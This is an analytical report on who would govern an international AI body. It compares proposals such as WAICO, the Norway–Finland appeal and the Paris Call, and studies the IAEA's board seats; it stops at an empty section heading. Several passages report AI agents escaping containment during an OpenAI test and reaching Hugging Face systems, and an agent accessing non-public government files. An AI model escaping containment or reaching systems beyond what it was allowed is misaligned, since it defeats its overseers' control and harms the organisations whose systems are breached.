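# Who should run an international AI body: proposals, seats, leaders and experts

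## What an international AI body would do and whose seats are in dispute

An international AI body is a standing organisation, existing or proposed, through which several states assess artificial intelligence, set rules for it or inspect it. The United Nations already runs two. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) consists of forty experts who write a yearly assessment, which they present at a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue). Neither can regulate anyone, as the United Nations states in its published questions and answers about the panel. In 2026 many heads of government, and some company executives, asked for something stronger. Any stronger body would have to settle which states vote, who runs the staff, which scientists its members should believe, and whether the companies that build the technology get a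 seat.

Frontier laboratories are the companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Calls for an international body grew in 2026 because the laboratories' systems escaped containment during testing and some of their executives began to warn about the pace of development. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes two incidents. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped containment in an OpenAI evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health-statistics portal. At that month's UN General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to the UN count in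 Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

### Five functions

An international AI body could do any of five jobs.

1. Scientific assessment. Experts review existing research and report what it shows, leaving the choice of policy to governments. The UN AI Panel does this for AI, outside the military field.
2. Standards. Members agree on common technical rules, which each state then applies at home. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, does this for air travel.
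3. Verification. Outsiders check that a state or company does what it has promised. The International Atomic Energy Agency (the nuclear agency) does this when its inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.
4. Joint research. States pool money and staff for work that none of them would do as well alone, as European governments do at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva.
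5. A forum for talks. Governments meet regularly to compare notes and, sometimes, to bargain. The Global Dialogue is a forum of this kind, open to every UN member state.

People who want a new body disagree about which of these organisations it should resemble. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared his proposed body to the nuclear agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* argues for aviation instead, because governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the start, whereas AI, like flying, is already part of ordinary life and commerce. The aviation comparison seems right for everyday AI products, but the nuclear one fits better for the most capable models, which only a few companies can build.

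In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, ask UN member states to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Convening states depends on verification, because someone with access to a model must first measure whether it has crossed a threshold. The appeal names no threshold and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at launch. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed.

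The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has asked for a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists its contents, which range from common approaches to testing to independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Guterres's envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, described it as neither a treaty nor regulation, only something countries could use to build their own safety arrangements. By that description, its role is to set standards. Without legal force, it could not require laboratories to let evaluators in, so whether it would also verify anything depends on who else could require that.

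An international AI body's function determines which seats are most worth contesting. An assessment body depends on its scientists. A standards body needs engineers who know the systems from the inside, many of whom work for the frontier laboratories. In a verification body, more power lies with the executive head, whose inspectors make findings, and with the states that vote on how to respond. In a joint research body, the governments that fund the work will expect a large say. In a forum, much of the dispute is over who may attend and who may speak.

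### Four kinds of place

The UN and Barbados held a summit in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres co-hosted. The UN expected about 150 people, including ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat, Chinese experts, industry leaders, members of the UN AI Panel and the heads of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test AI models. These participants had gained their places in four different ways.

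A state delegate speaks for a government and can commit it. The government chooses the delegate and can recall them at any time, so the organisation has no say over the delegate's competence, but it does decide which states get a seat. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) sorted fifteen AI governance bodies and texts by their rules of entry. Four are open to any state, four admit states that share certain values, three are regional, three are clubs, and one, the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), screens for capability. They also found that the bodies with a values test lean towards rights and safety, while those open to all give more room to sovereignty and development. Outsiders can check the rules of entry more easily than this second finding, which calls for some caution because it rests on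 the researchers' own scores for a sample they chose. Four of the five researchers also work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the organisation they are studying was proposed by China.

For small states, having a seat at all is the main goal. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained in Bridgetown that they often have no chance to give their view on rules that affect them. Guterres said there that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. He presumably meant something narrower, since UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. Still, the smaller meetings of the preceding years had clearly left out most governments.

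An international body has one executive head, usually called the director general or secretary-general, who runs the staff. The post can't be shared out by region or split between rivals, so the selection process has to find one person whom states with opposed interests will all tolerate for years. Scientific distinction helps less than the ability to manage an organisation and give a powerful member bad news. The UN was filling such a post in 2026, since Guterres leaves office at the end of December. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of the race to 21 April, when four candidates began to make their case in live-broadcast dialogues.

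An expert serving in a personal capacity speaks for no state or employer, and much of the value of the advice comes from that independence. If governments could appoint whomever they liked, the experts would in effect be more delegates. Selectors therefore have to consider each candidate's scientific record, the mix of disciplines and countries across the group, and any conflicts of interest, meaning financial, professional or personal ties that could bias a member's judgement or appear to. Members of the UN AI Panel must disclose such ties. The distinction between expert and delegate mattered at Bridgetown, where the American diplomat could speak for the US government but the Chinese experts could not speak for theirs, unless they had undisclosed instructions.

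Hosts invite guests for what the guests know or control. Guests have no vote, and their place ends with the meeting. The United Nations' *Concept Note High level Multi Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch Global Dialogue* (2025) distinguished guests from delegates at the September 2025 launch. States signed up through an online platform and had three minutes each, or five when speaking for a group, with non-governmental speakers at intervals among them. Hosts need some freedom to choose guests, since a two-day meeting would struggle to hold elections for its audience. This becomes a problem when the guests matter more than the members. Guterres told the Bridgetown summit that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", and those companies attend UN meetings on AI as guests.

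### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Arguments about who should hold seats need some measure of success. Scholars commonly judge scientific advice to governments by three standards, which come from *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) and the journal article *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). Information is credible if its audience finds it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is relevant, or salient in Cash and colleagues' term, if it bears on a decision the audience faces and arrives in time for it. The process is legitimate if the audience regards it as fair, unbiased and attentive to their concerns.

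Salience, credibility and legitimacy are all judgements by an audience, so one government can trust a report that another dismisses. Few ministers can check the science themselves, so they judge credibility by proxy, as Cash and colleagues put it, using the procedure, the organisation's reputation and who took part. They also judge legitimacy partly by who took part. A membership list is so contentious because readers use the same forty names to judge both credibility and legitimacy.

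A report also has to meet all three criteria at once. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment as an example. Its main audience, the states in the biodiversity treaty, had little interest in the questions its scientists had chosen and largely ignored it.

Efforts to raise one standard can lower another. The creators of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (the climate panel) prioritized credibility through peer review and rigorous vetting of participants. Participants from developing countries then began to ask why the process included so few scientists and perspectives from their part of the world. The more the vetting rests on scientific record, the more places go to countries with well-funded universities, and the less fair the result looks from elsewhere. But choosing members by geography can make the science look political. Cash and colleagues cite the early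 climate panel as a case of neglected legitimacy. They did not measure how much credibility a fairer panel would have lost, so the trade-off here is plausible but unproven.

An international AI body could partly resolve the dispute over seats by having a broad membership choose the questions and then a narrower one answer them. The first national climate assessment in the United States began with regional groups of interested people, who helped decide what the study should ask, before moving to a more selective group of experts.

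Cash and colleagues based their scheme on cases in water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries. Later researchers have applied it to health, where *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* uses it but calls the standards quality, relevance and legitimacy. None of this work concerns AI. Relevance is probably the standard most at risk in AI, because the systems change every few months and a yearly report may be out of date when governments read it. The UN AI Panel can issue shorter thematic briefs between its annual reports, which should help.

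### Chronology, November 2023 to November 2026

- November 2023: Britain hosted the first of the AI summits, a series of government-run meetings, at Bletchley Park, where governments also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair.
- May 2024: At the Seoul summit governments decided to link their AI safety institutes in an international network, according to Bay News 9's *Biden administration set to host global summit on AI safety in November* (2024).
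- September 2024: UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, the agreement behind both the UN AI Panel and the Global Dialogue.
- February 2025: France hosted the next AI summit in Paris.
- July 2025: China's premier, Li Qiang, announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai.
- 26 August 2025: The UN General Assembly created the UN AI Panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus.
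- 25 September 2025: The UN launched the Global Dialogue in New York and opened applications for the panel.
- February 2026: The General Assembly appointed the panel's forty members.
- February 2026: India hosted the AI summit in New Delhi.
- 3 March 2026: The panel met for the first time and elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.
- July 2026: The Global Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva.
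- July 2026: OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and reached Hugging Face.
- 21 September 2026: Norway and Finland published their call for control of frontier AI models.
- 21 September 2026: The UN AI Panel released its first thematic brief, which Guterres welcomed in a message that Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reproduces.
- September 2026: US President Donald Trump and a group of technology executives signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.
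- 9 November 2026: President Emmanuel Macron of France announced the Paris Call for AI Security, with seven companies taking part by the count in Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) and 11 "AI leaders" by Macron's own count two weeks later.
- 23 November 2026: At the Bridgetown summit Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported.

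## The main proposals and how each would be governed

Most proposals for an international AI body describe its work in some detail but hardly mention who would control it. In political proposals, this omission is probably deliberate. A president can sign a statement calling for verification without deciding whether the United States and Kenya would have one vote each, and fewer presidents would sign if the statement specified this. The omission is harder to justify in academic designs, though they explain more about how a body could enforce its rules.

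### Designs from 2023 to 2025

In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI. It would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards and limit how widely a company deployed them. They wanted it to concentrate on catastrophic risk and leave matters such as what a chatbot may say to individual countries. The proposal names no members, board, voting rule or way of choosing a head, and it gives laboratories no role other than being inspected.

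Two months later, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Lewis Ho and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, divided the work among four bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus, much as the climate panel does. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative, run jointly by governments and companies, would widen access to the technology. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and model access they need to work on safety. The last two would depend on companies' goodwill, because companies own the models. Ho and colleagues also worried that a safety project would take researchers away from the laboratories, where their work may do more good. They did not specify who would vote in the four bodies or lead them.

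*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than inspect companies. It would set minimum standards for how a government oversees AI and judge whether each state's rules and regulators met them. States would enforce the standards by refusing to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from an uncertified country, and they could also refuse to sell that country specialised chips. Companies would answer only to their home regulator. Aviation works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments, which license airlines. The import ban looks like the weak part of the proposal, since a customs officer can't see which model helped to design a car. Any governing board would also face a difficult vote if the United States or China failed to meet the standards.

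*International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos also published in 2023, identifies seven models. Five are close to the familiar jobs of scientific assessment, political consensus, coordination of rules, enforcement and joint research. The other two are emergency response and the distribution of benefits. Both have since proved important, because the first thing the United States and China agreed on was a channel for emergencies, and poorer states mostly ask for a share of the benefits.

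In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed four institutions designed to support one another.

- National regulation would apply to any training run above a threshold of computing power, which several governments had set at about 10^26 operations. Companies would notify the government before such a run, and regulators could later require approval before training or release.
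- An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national regimes. Like the nuclear agency, it would have two mandates, one to spread the benefits of the technology and one to check safeguards.
- A Secure Chips Agreement would stop states without a certified regime from importing the most advanced chips.
- A partnership of the United States, its allies and companies would carry out the largest training runs itself, at heavily secured sites.

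The scheme depends on access to chips. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods under export control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. He also describes a way to check for secret training runs. An auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is working on.

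Belfield would start the agency from existing institutions. Governments would first run joint tests, then develop their network of AI safety institutes and agree on safeguards through the AI summits, before beginning to monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. He acknowledges that the plan mainly assumes progress will keep coming from ever larger amounts of computing power. If better algorithms or training spread over many small sites made large data centres unnecessary, inspectors would be monitoring the wrong places. The fourth institution also creates a political difficulty, because it would be hard for one alliance to build the most powerful AI while asking its rivals to trust an impartial agency. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the project's last phase.

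Mark Robinson also argued for an International AI Agency in 2025, so at least the name was in some use before heads of government took up the idea.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's proposal is the only one that has become an organisation with member states. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China. WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental body, and the agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter.

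WAICO's function is cooperation, with an emphasis on development. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the Global South. Nothing in its published aims suggests that it would have inspectors. China proposed WAICO as a body that any sovereign state could join, without a test of its political values. Guey and colleagues argue that no established body combines such open entry with a development agenda. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, comes close, since it admits every state and works to narrow the digital divide, but they argue that it is a technical agency and does not make general rules for AI.

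How WAICO would govern itself is much less clear. In June 2026, a month before the signing, Guey and colleagues scored fifteen bodies and texts, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO scored one out of five, tied for the lowest. It has since gained a founding agreement and a list of founders. Xinhua's accounts mention no governing board, voting rule, budget, method of choosing a head or place for companies. *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026), a foreign report on the terms, also relied on Xinhua, which is Chinese state media.

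The voting rule will matter most. If each member has one vote, a group of small states could outvote China in the organisation it founded and hosts. If votes are weighted by contributions, China will presumably control the organisation, and the promise of equality will be hard to keep.

### The September 2026 statement

The appeal by the Norwegian and Finnish leaders calls for a new institution, but its signatories also want companies to adopt safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and outside evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise. The demand on companies is odd, because only governments can make testing mandatory.

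*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries at launch. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Spain, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, along with the president of the European Commission and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and Bahrain. Eleven of the countries are European, and none is in Latin America or the Caribbean. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds Japan and India to the four large absentees already named.

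The text barely describes how the body would be governed. The members would presumably be UN member states, since it addresses them. It doesn't mention a governing board, a vote or an executive head, or specify who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold. It requires companies to let evaluators in but doesn't offer the companies a seat. Some of these omissions are reasonable in a one-page appeal meant to start negotiations, but they mean we can infer little from a signature about what a government would accept. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained his signature in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* by saying that the risks cross borders. A government could believe that and still refuse to let a foreign inspector into its data centres.

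### The Paris Call and the Bridgetown call

The Paris Call for AI Security of 9 November 2026 gives laboratories a more prominent place, with companies signing alongside governments. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promised to disclose the known capabilities and risks of their models, admit qualified independent evaluators, and build in ways to shut a system down. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale harm. The signatories will publish non-sensitive test results in a common public repository. So far, they have only agreed to study a specific mechanism for international cooperation, and they have no board, vote or head to supervise the promises.

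Two weeks later, at Bridgetown, António Guterres asked for more than the Paris signatories had promised. He called on states to develop, within a year, "a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management", with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. But in his statement at the close of the summit, he asked member states only to begin discussions on such a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). A government could satisfy the second request by holding one meeting, whereas the first would require a finished text by November 2027. Guterres will have left office almost eleven months before then, so his successor will have to decide how seriously to take the deadline.

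The proposal mostly covers standards and testing, and Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* also mentions help for countries that can't carry out the measures alone. Guterres insisted that the UN had the legitimacy to lead because every country is represented in it. He didn't specify a governing organ, a voting rule, a head or a seat for the laboratories, or say whether the independent overseers would be a new agency, existing institutes or private auditors.

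Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* described the hosts' closing declaration as a political appeal without firm funding. A proposed fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity has an initial target of about three billion dollars, but the declaration names no donors. Some participants suggested that neighbouring countries share AI processors. Such help was probably worth more to many of the governments present than a seat on a board, because a state without engineers or computing power can vote on safety rules but can't check whether anyone follows them.

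### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Main function | Members | Decisions and leadership | Place of the laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Inspection of the most powerful systems | Unspecified | Unspecified | Under inspection |
| Ho and colleagues, 2023 | Assessment, standards, access and safety research, in four bodies | Differ by body | Unspecified | Partners in access and research |
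| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Certification of states | States | Certifies states, which regulate their own companies | Answer to their home regulator |
| Belfield's agency, 2024 | Safeguards, monitoring and shared benefits | States, with access to chips as the reward | Grows out of the AI summits and the safety institutes | Regulated at home, with audits of data centres |
| WAICO, signed July 2026 | Cooperation and development | 29 founding states | No board, voting rule or head in the official accounts | None mentioned |
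| September statement, 2026 | Standards, verification and meetings at thresholds | UN member states, by implication | Unspecified | Must accept testing, no seat |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Shared testing and incident reports | Governments and companies that sign | Signatories will study a mechanism | Signatories |
| Guterres's framework, November 2026 | Common testing, standards and oversight | UN member states | Unspecified | Must accept independent evaluation |

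None of the four texts from 2026 has a known voting rule. According to research cited by Guey and colleagues, states choose an international organisation's membership and voting rules to suit the problem they want it to solve. If that is right, governments can't settle the voting rules until they decide whether they want an inspectorate, a standards body or a development agency. The September statement is compatible with at least two of these.

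### The American refusal

The United States rejects global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the country rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over the technology, and he repeated the position at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. That month the United States also voted against the membership of the UN AI Panel, which has no power over anyone. President Trump brought technology executives together in September 2026, and the agreement they signed focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times.

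This is a serious obstacle to verification, because most of the frontier laboratories are American. An inspector could enter their offices only if American law or the companies allowed it. OpenAI, for example, could invite an inspector in, but it could also withdraw the invitation when the inspection was most needed.

Supporters of an international body can reply that the Americans object to central control and that several of the proposals contain very little of it. Guterres said in Bridgetown that he wanted compatible national approaches, not a single model for everyone. Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, American companies would answer to an American regulator. The US has also attended international meetings on AI safety. Its Treasury secretary was at the gathering that produced the Paris Call, though attendance doesn't commit a government to anything. This reply works well for assessment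 and standards but mostly fails for verification, because an outsider must be able to contradict the national regulator, and the current administration says it won't accept that.

### Going ahead without the leading AI states

The six large absentees from the September statement had different reasons for staying away, or at least different plans, so their absence does not mean that all six opposed an international body. Stanciuc reported that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), issued by the two countries in November, included international governance among its subjects. France organised the Paris Call, and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting. China had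 founded its own organisation two months before the September statement.

It is uncertain whether the states that did sign could achieve anything alone, but they can use access to their customers as leverage. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that access to markets should depend on accepting the Paris principles. Mia Mottley wanted Barbados to buy only models that gave it an off switch. A laboratory would not change its plans for Barbados alone, but it might for the European Union and a dozen other countries acting together. Trager and colleagues wanted to apply the same pressure through import bans, but these conditions would fall directly on the companies.

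Market access rules cover only models that are for sale. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, when there was no sale to forbid. Belfield's proposed chip restrictions would take effect before training begins, but they depend on American export controls. Without US cooperation, a coalition could therefore protect its own citizens from an unsafe product but could do little about an accident inside a laboratory in California.

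Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, has a different objection. He said that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* he argues that the European Union and the United States could act at once by enforcing existing European legislation and the laws against computer intrusion, and by making developers liable. He is right about the time. Even Belfield, who favours an agency, expects such institutions to take years or decades. But Spielkamp's remedy relies on two governments, one of which prefers self-regulation, and it gives other countries no say. Governments could enforce existing laws while they negotiate, but they might use the negotiations as an excuse to delay enforcement.

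### One body or several

Even if all governments take part, they may never create a single AI agency. Guey and colleagues describe earlier research that found more than a hundred institutions with some role in AI governance and no hierarchy among them. They read WAICO as an example of competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to contest the rules of existing ones. On this view, more bodies will follow, and companies and governments will be able to choose the one with the least demanding rules.

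The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) treats this fragmentation as an obstacle and recommends a system with the United Nations at its centre. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, and the contributors include staff of the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, an AI developer. The report also welcomes the plan for WAICO, so its contributors evidently saw no contradiction between a Chinese-led organisation and a UN-centred system.

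Other researchers are less worried about overlap. Peter Cihon and colleagues, whose 2020 study Guey and colleagues summarise, found that fragmentation has costs but also lets competing forums experiment and adapt. Some of those involved also seem not to regard the projects as rivals. Kazakhstan is a founding member of WAICO and also signed the September statement. Guterres attended the WAICO signing in July. In September he endorsed the search for a new institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), and in November he made a call of his own.

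The harm from overlap between bodies probably depends on their function. Two organisations that train engineers in poor countries can both do useful work. Two scientific panels can check each other, although a government that dislikes one report will cite the other. Competing standards are more expensive, because a company has to meet both sets or choose between markets. Overlap does the most harm in verification, because if one inspectorate clears a model and another rejects it, each group of states will believe its own inspectorate and the dispute will remain unresolved. The case for a single body that includes every leading AI state is therefore strongest for verification, which is also the function the United States is least willing to accept.

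### Why the UN's advisers did not recommend an agency

A UN advisory body had already considered an international agency and did not recommend one at that stage. Guterres appointed the 39 experts of this High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in 2023, and they published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. They thought a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, might become necessary if the risks of AI grew more serious and more concentrated. In the meantime they preferred lighter arrangements that could start quickly: a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, help with building capacity, a fund and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. Member states took up the first two, which became the UN AI Panel and the Global Dialogue.

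Their advice depended on how serious and how concentrated the risks were, and both conditions have changed since. The escapes of 2026 make the risks look more serious than they did in 2024. Guterres said in Bridgetown that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon lay with two countries and a limited number of companies. He was speaking only of weapons, and the advisers had a wider range of risks in mind, but few companies can build the most capable models for any purpose. The question can reasonably be considered open again. The advisers also argued that governments will agree to light institutions more readily than to strong ones. If anything, that argument is stronger now, because the United States voted against even the panel.

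### What the United States and China could do between themselves

The Straits Times reported that senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September 2026, the day before Stubb and Støre published their appeal, and promised further talks on AI safety. After Trump and Xi met later that week, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November.

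A bilateral dialogue avoids most disputes over seats because it has only two members. Neither can outvote the other, so they don't need to negotiate a voting rule. They also don't need a director general. AI laboratories have no formal role, though each government can consult those in its own country.

The incident channel could be useful soon. Suppose an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials in Beijing would have to decide within hours whether the American state was attacking them. A call from Washington that admitted the accident and explained how to stop the agents might prevent a dangerous response. No international agency could do this as fast, and the channel would work even if the two governments agreed on nothing else about AI.

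The dialogue could also address questions the September signatories left open, such as which capabilities should count as a threshold and which tests would show that a model had reached it. If the two leading AI powers agreed on a measurement, other states would have good reason to adopt it, and a later international body could start from a definition its most important members already accepted. Soviet and American negotiators similarly worked out much of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty between themselves before other states joined it.

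Such talks can't replace a wider body for the remaining states, which would live under whatever the two governments agreed, with no way to check it. They also break down easily, since either president can end them after a quarrel about tariffs or Taiwan. American and Chinese officials also have reasons to keep embarrassing incidents from everyone else, whereas an independent inspectorate would have to report them to its members. After the Bridgetown summit, Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either government had committed to Guterres's framework.

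## How the nuclear agency divides seats between states, and what carries over to AI

Supporters of an international AI body usually cite the nuclear agency for its inspectors. Its seating rule is just as relevant, because the United States, Russia and China all accept it even though each has only one vote.

### The 35 seats

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has about 180 member states, which meet once a year in a General Conference. Between those meetings, a Board of Governors made up of 35 states makes most of the decisions. Article VI of the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, sets out two routes to a seat on the board.

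The outgoing board designates some of the members. It starts with the ten states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", then adds the most advanced state from any of eight world regions not represented among those ten. In practice this adds three states, for a total of 13 designated seats.

The General Conference elects the other 22 members. Latin America gets five seats, Western Europe and Africa four each, Eastern Europe three, the Middle East and South Asia together two, and South East Asia and the Far East one each. The last two seats move among the African, Asian and Pacific regions.

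Elected states serve two years and must then sit out at least one term. Designated states serve only one year, but the board can name the same states again every year, and it generally has. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history based on the agency's archives, records that by 1969 the United States was already speaking of "11 de facto permanent members".

Each board member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority of those voting. The board needs a two-thirds majority to set the size of the budget. The General Conference needs two thirds for financial questions, changes to the Statute and suspending a member that persistently breaks the rules. Each body can require two thirds for other subjects it decides. The board can find by a simple majority that a state has broken its safeguards promises, unless it has chosen to require two thirds for such findings.

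If all 35 members vote, a simple majority takes 18 votes and the two-thirds majority needed for a budget takes 24, so any 12 members can block a budget. The 22 elected states can win any ordinary vote on their own, but they need at least two of the 13 designated states to pass a budget. The designated states, which are the technical leaders, can block a budget if they vote together, but they cannot block a resolution criticizing them if all the elected states support it.

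### Why the founders favoured the technical leaders

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953 to allocate nuclear material for peaceful use, and few states had any to give. The first American draft of the Statute, in 1955, reserved ten of 16 board seats for the main contributors of nuclear material and technical help. Belgium, then a leading producer of raw material, argued that producers had a right to be on the board because there would be no agency without them.

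The founders also wanted the states that understood the technology to always take part. Italy, with India's approval, later described the original idea as a compromise between fair shares for each region and the continuous participation of the most advanced states. Those states also had leverage, because the Statute could take effect only after 18 states had ratified it, including at least three of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada.

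In the 1956 negotiations, India warned that a board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation" in the atomic age. Burma feared a monopoly, and Egypt wanted any state that claimed technical superiority to prove it. The 12 negotiating governments settled on 23 seats. Thirteen were designated, but three of those had to go to a different state every year. India had also proposed dividing the world into eight regions, and it took the designated seat for South Asia.

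The Belgian argument only partly applies to AI. An AI inspectorate would have no material to hand out, so it could operate without gifts from the leading states. A body that shared computing power could not. The case for having the leaders' expertise on the board is stronger. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel, 2026). The leading AI states also have more leverage over an AI body than the leading nuclear states had over the nuclear agency in 1956, because there are fewer of them.

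### How hard the seats are to change

The board grew from 23 seats to 25 in 1963 and 34 in 1973, mostly to make room for newly independent states. Africa's experience shows why a new body should put regional seats in writing. According to South Africa's delegate, the negotiators had an unwritten understanding that Africa and the Middle East would get one of three unallocated seats. Morocco ran for one of those seats at the first election in 1957 and lost. In 1961 the General Conference approved two more elected seats, with a guaranteed share for Africa and the Middle East, but at the same session it again failed to elect an African state. The board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part without a vote, which some members called second-class membership.

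When China joined the agency in 1984, the board agreed without discussion to recommend a designated seat for it as a technical leader, which brought the board to 35 seats. By then, members had already spent seven years arguing over a few extra elected seats for Africa, the Middle East and South Asia.

The General Conference settled that argument on paper in 1999, when it approved a board of 43. The amendment takes effect only once two thirds of all members accept it. By 2025, 68 of the required 120 had done so, only eight of them since 2017. At that rate, reaching 120 would take another half century, even if the agency admitted no new members.

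The amendment also requires both the board and the General Conference to approve, by 90% of votes, a list that places every member in a region. When Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft existed, some said such a list would be too sensitive to exist, and others said there were several drafts. One obstacle has been Arab states' objection to placing Israel in the Middle East group. Twelve members still belong to no region and so can't stand for election. Kazakhstan was in the same position for three decades, until the Far East group admitted it after the 2025 General Conference.

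An AI body would face a similar problem over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge chips. The nuclear agency's first board had rotating seats for producers of raw material. The closest equivalent in AI is the makers of chips and chipmaking machines. The Netherlands, home of the machine maker ASML, could take such a seat without much trouble, but China would almost certainly oppose one for Taiwan.

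### A 35-seat board for AI

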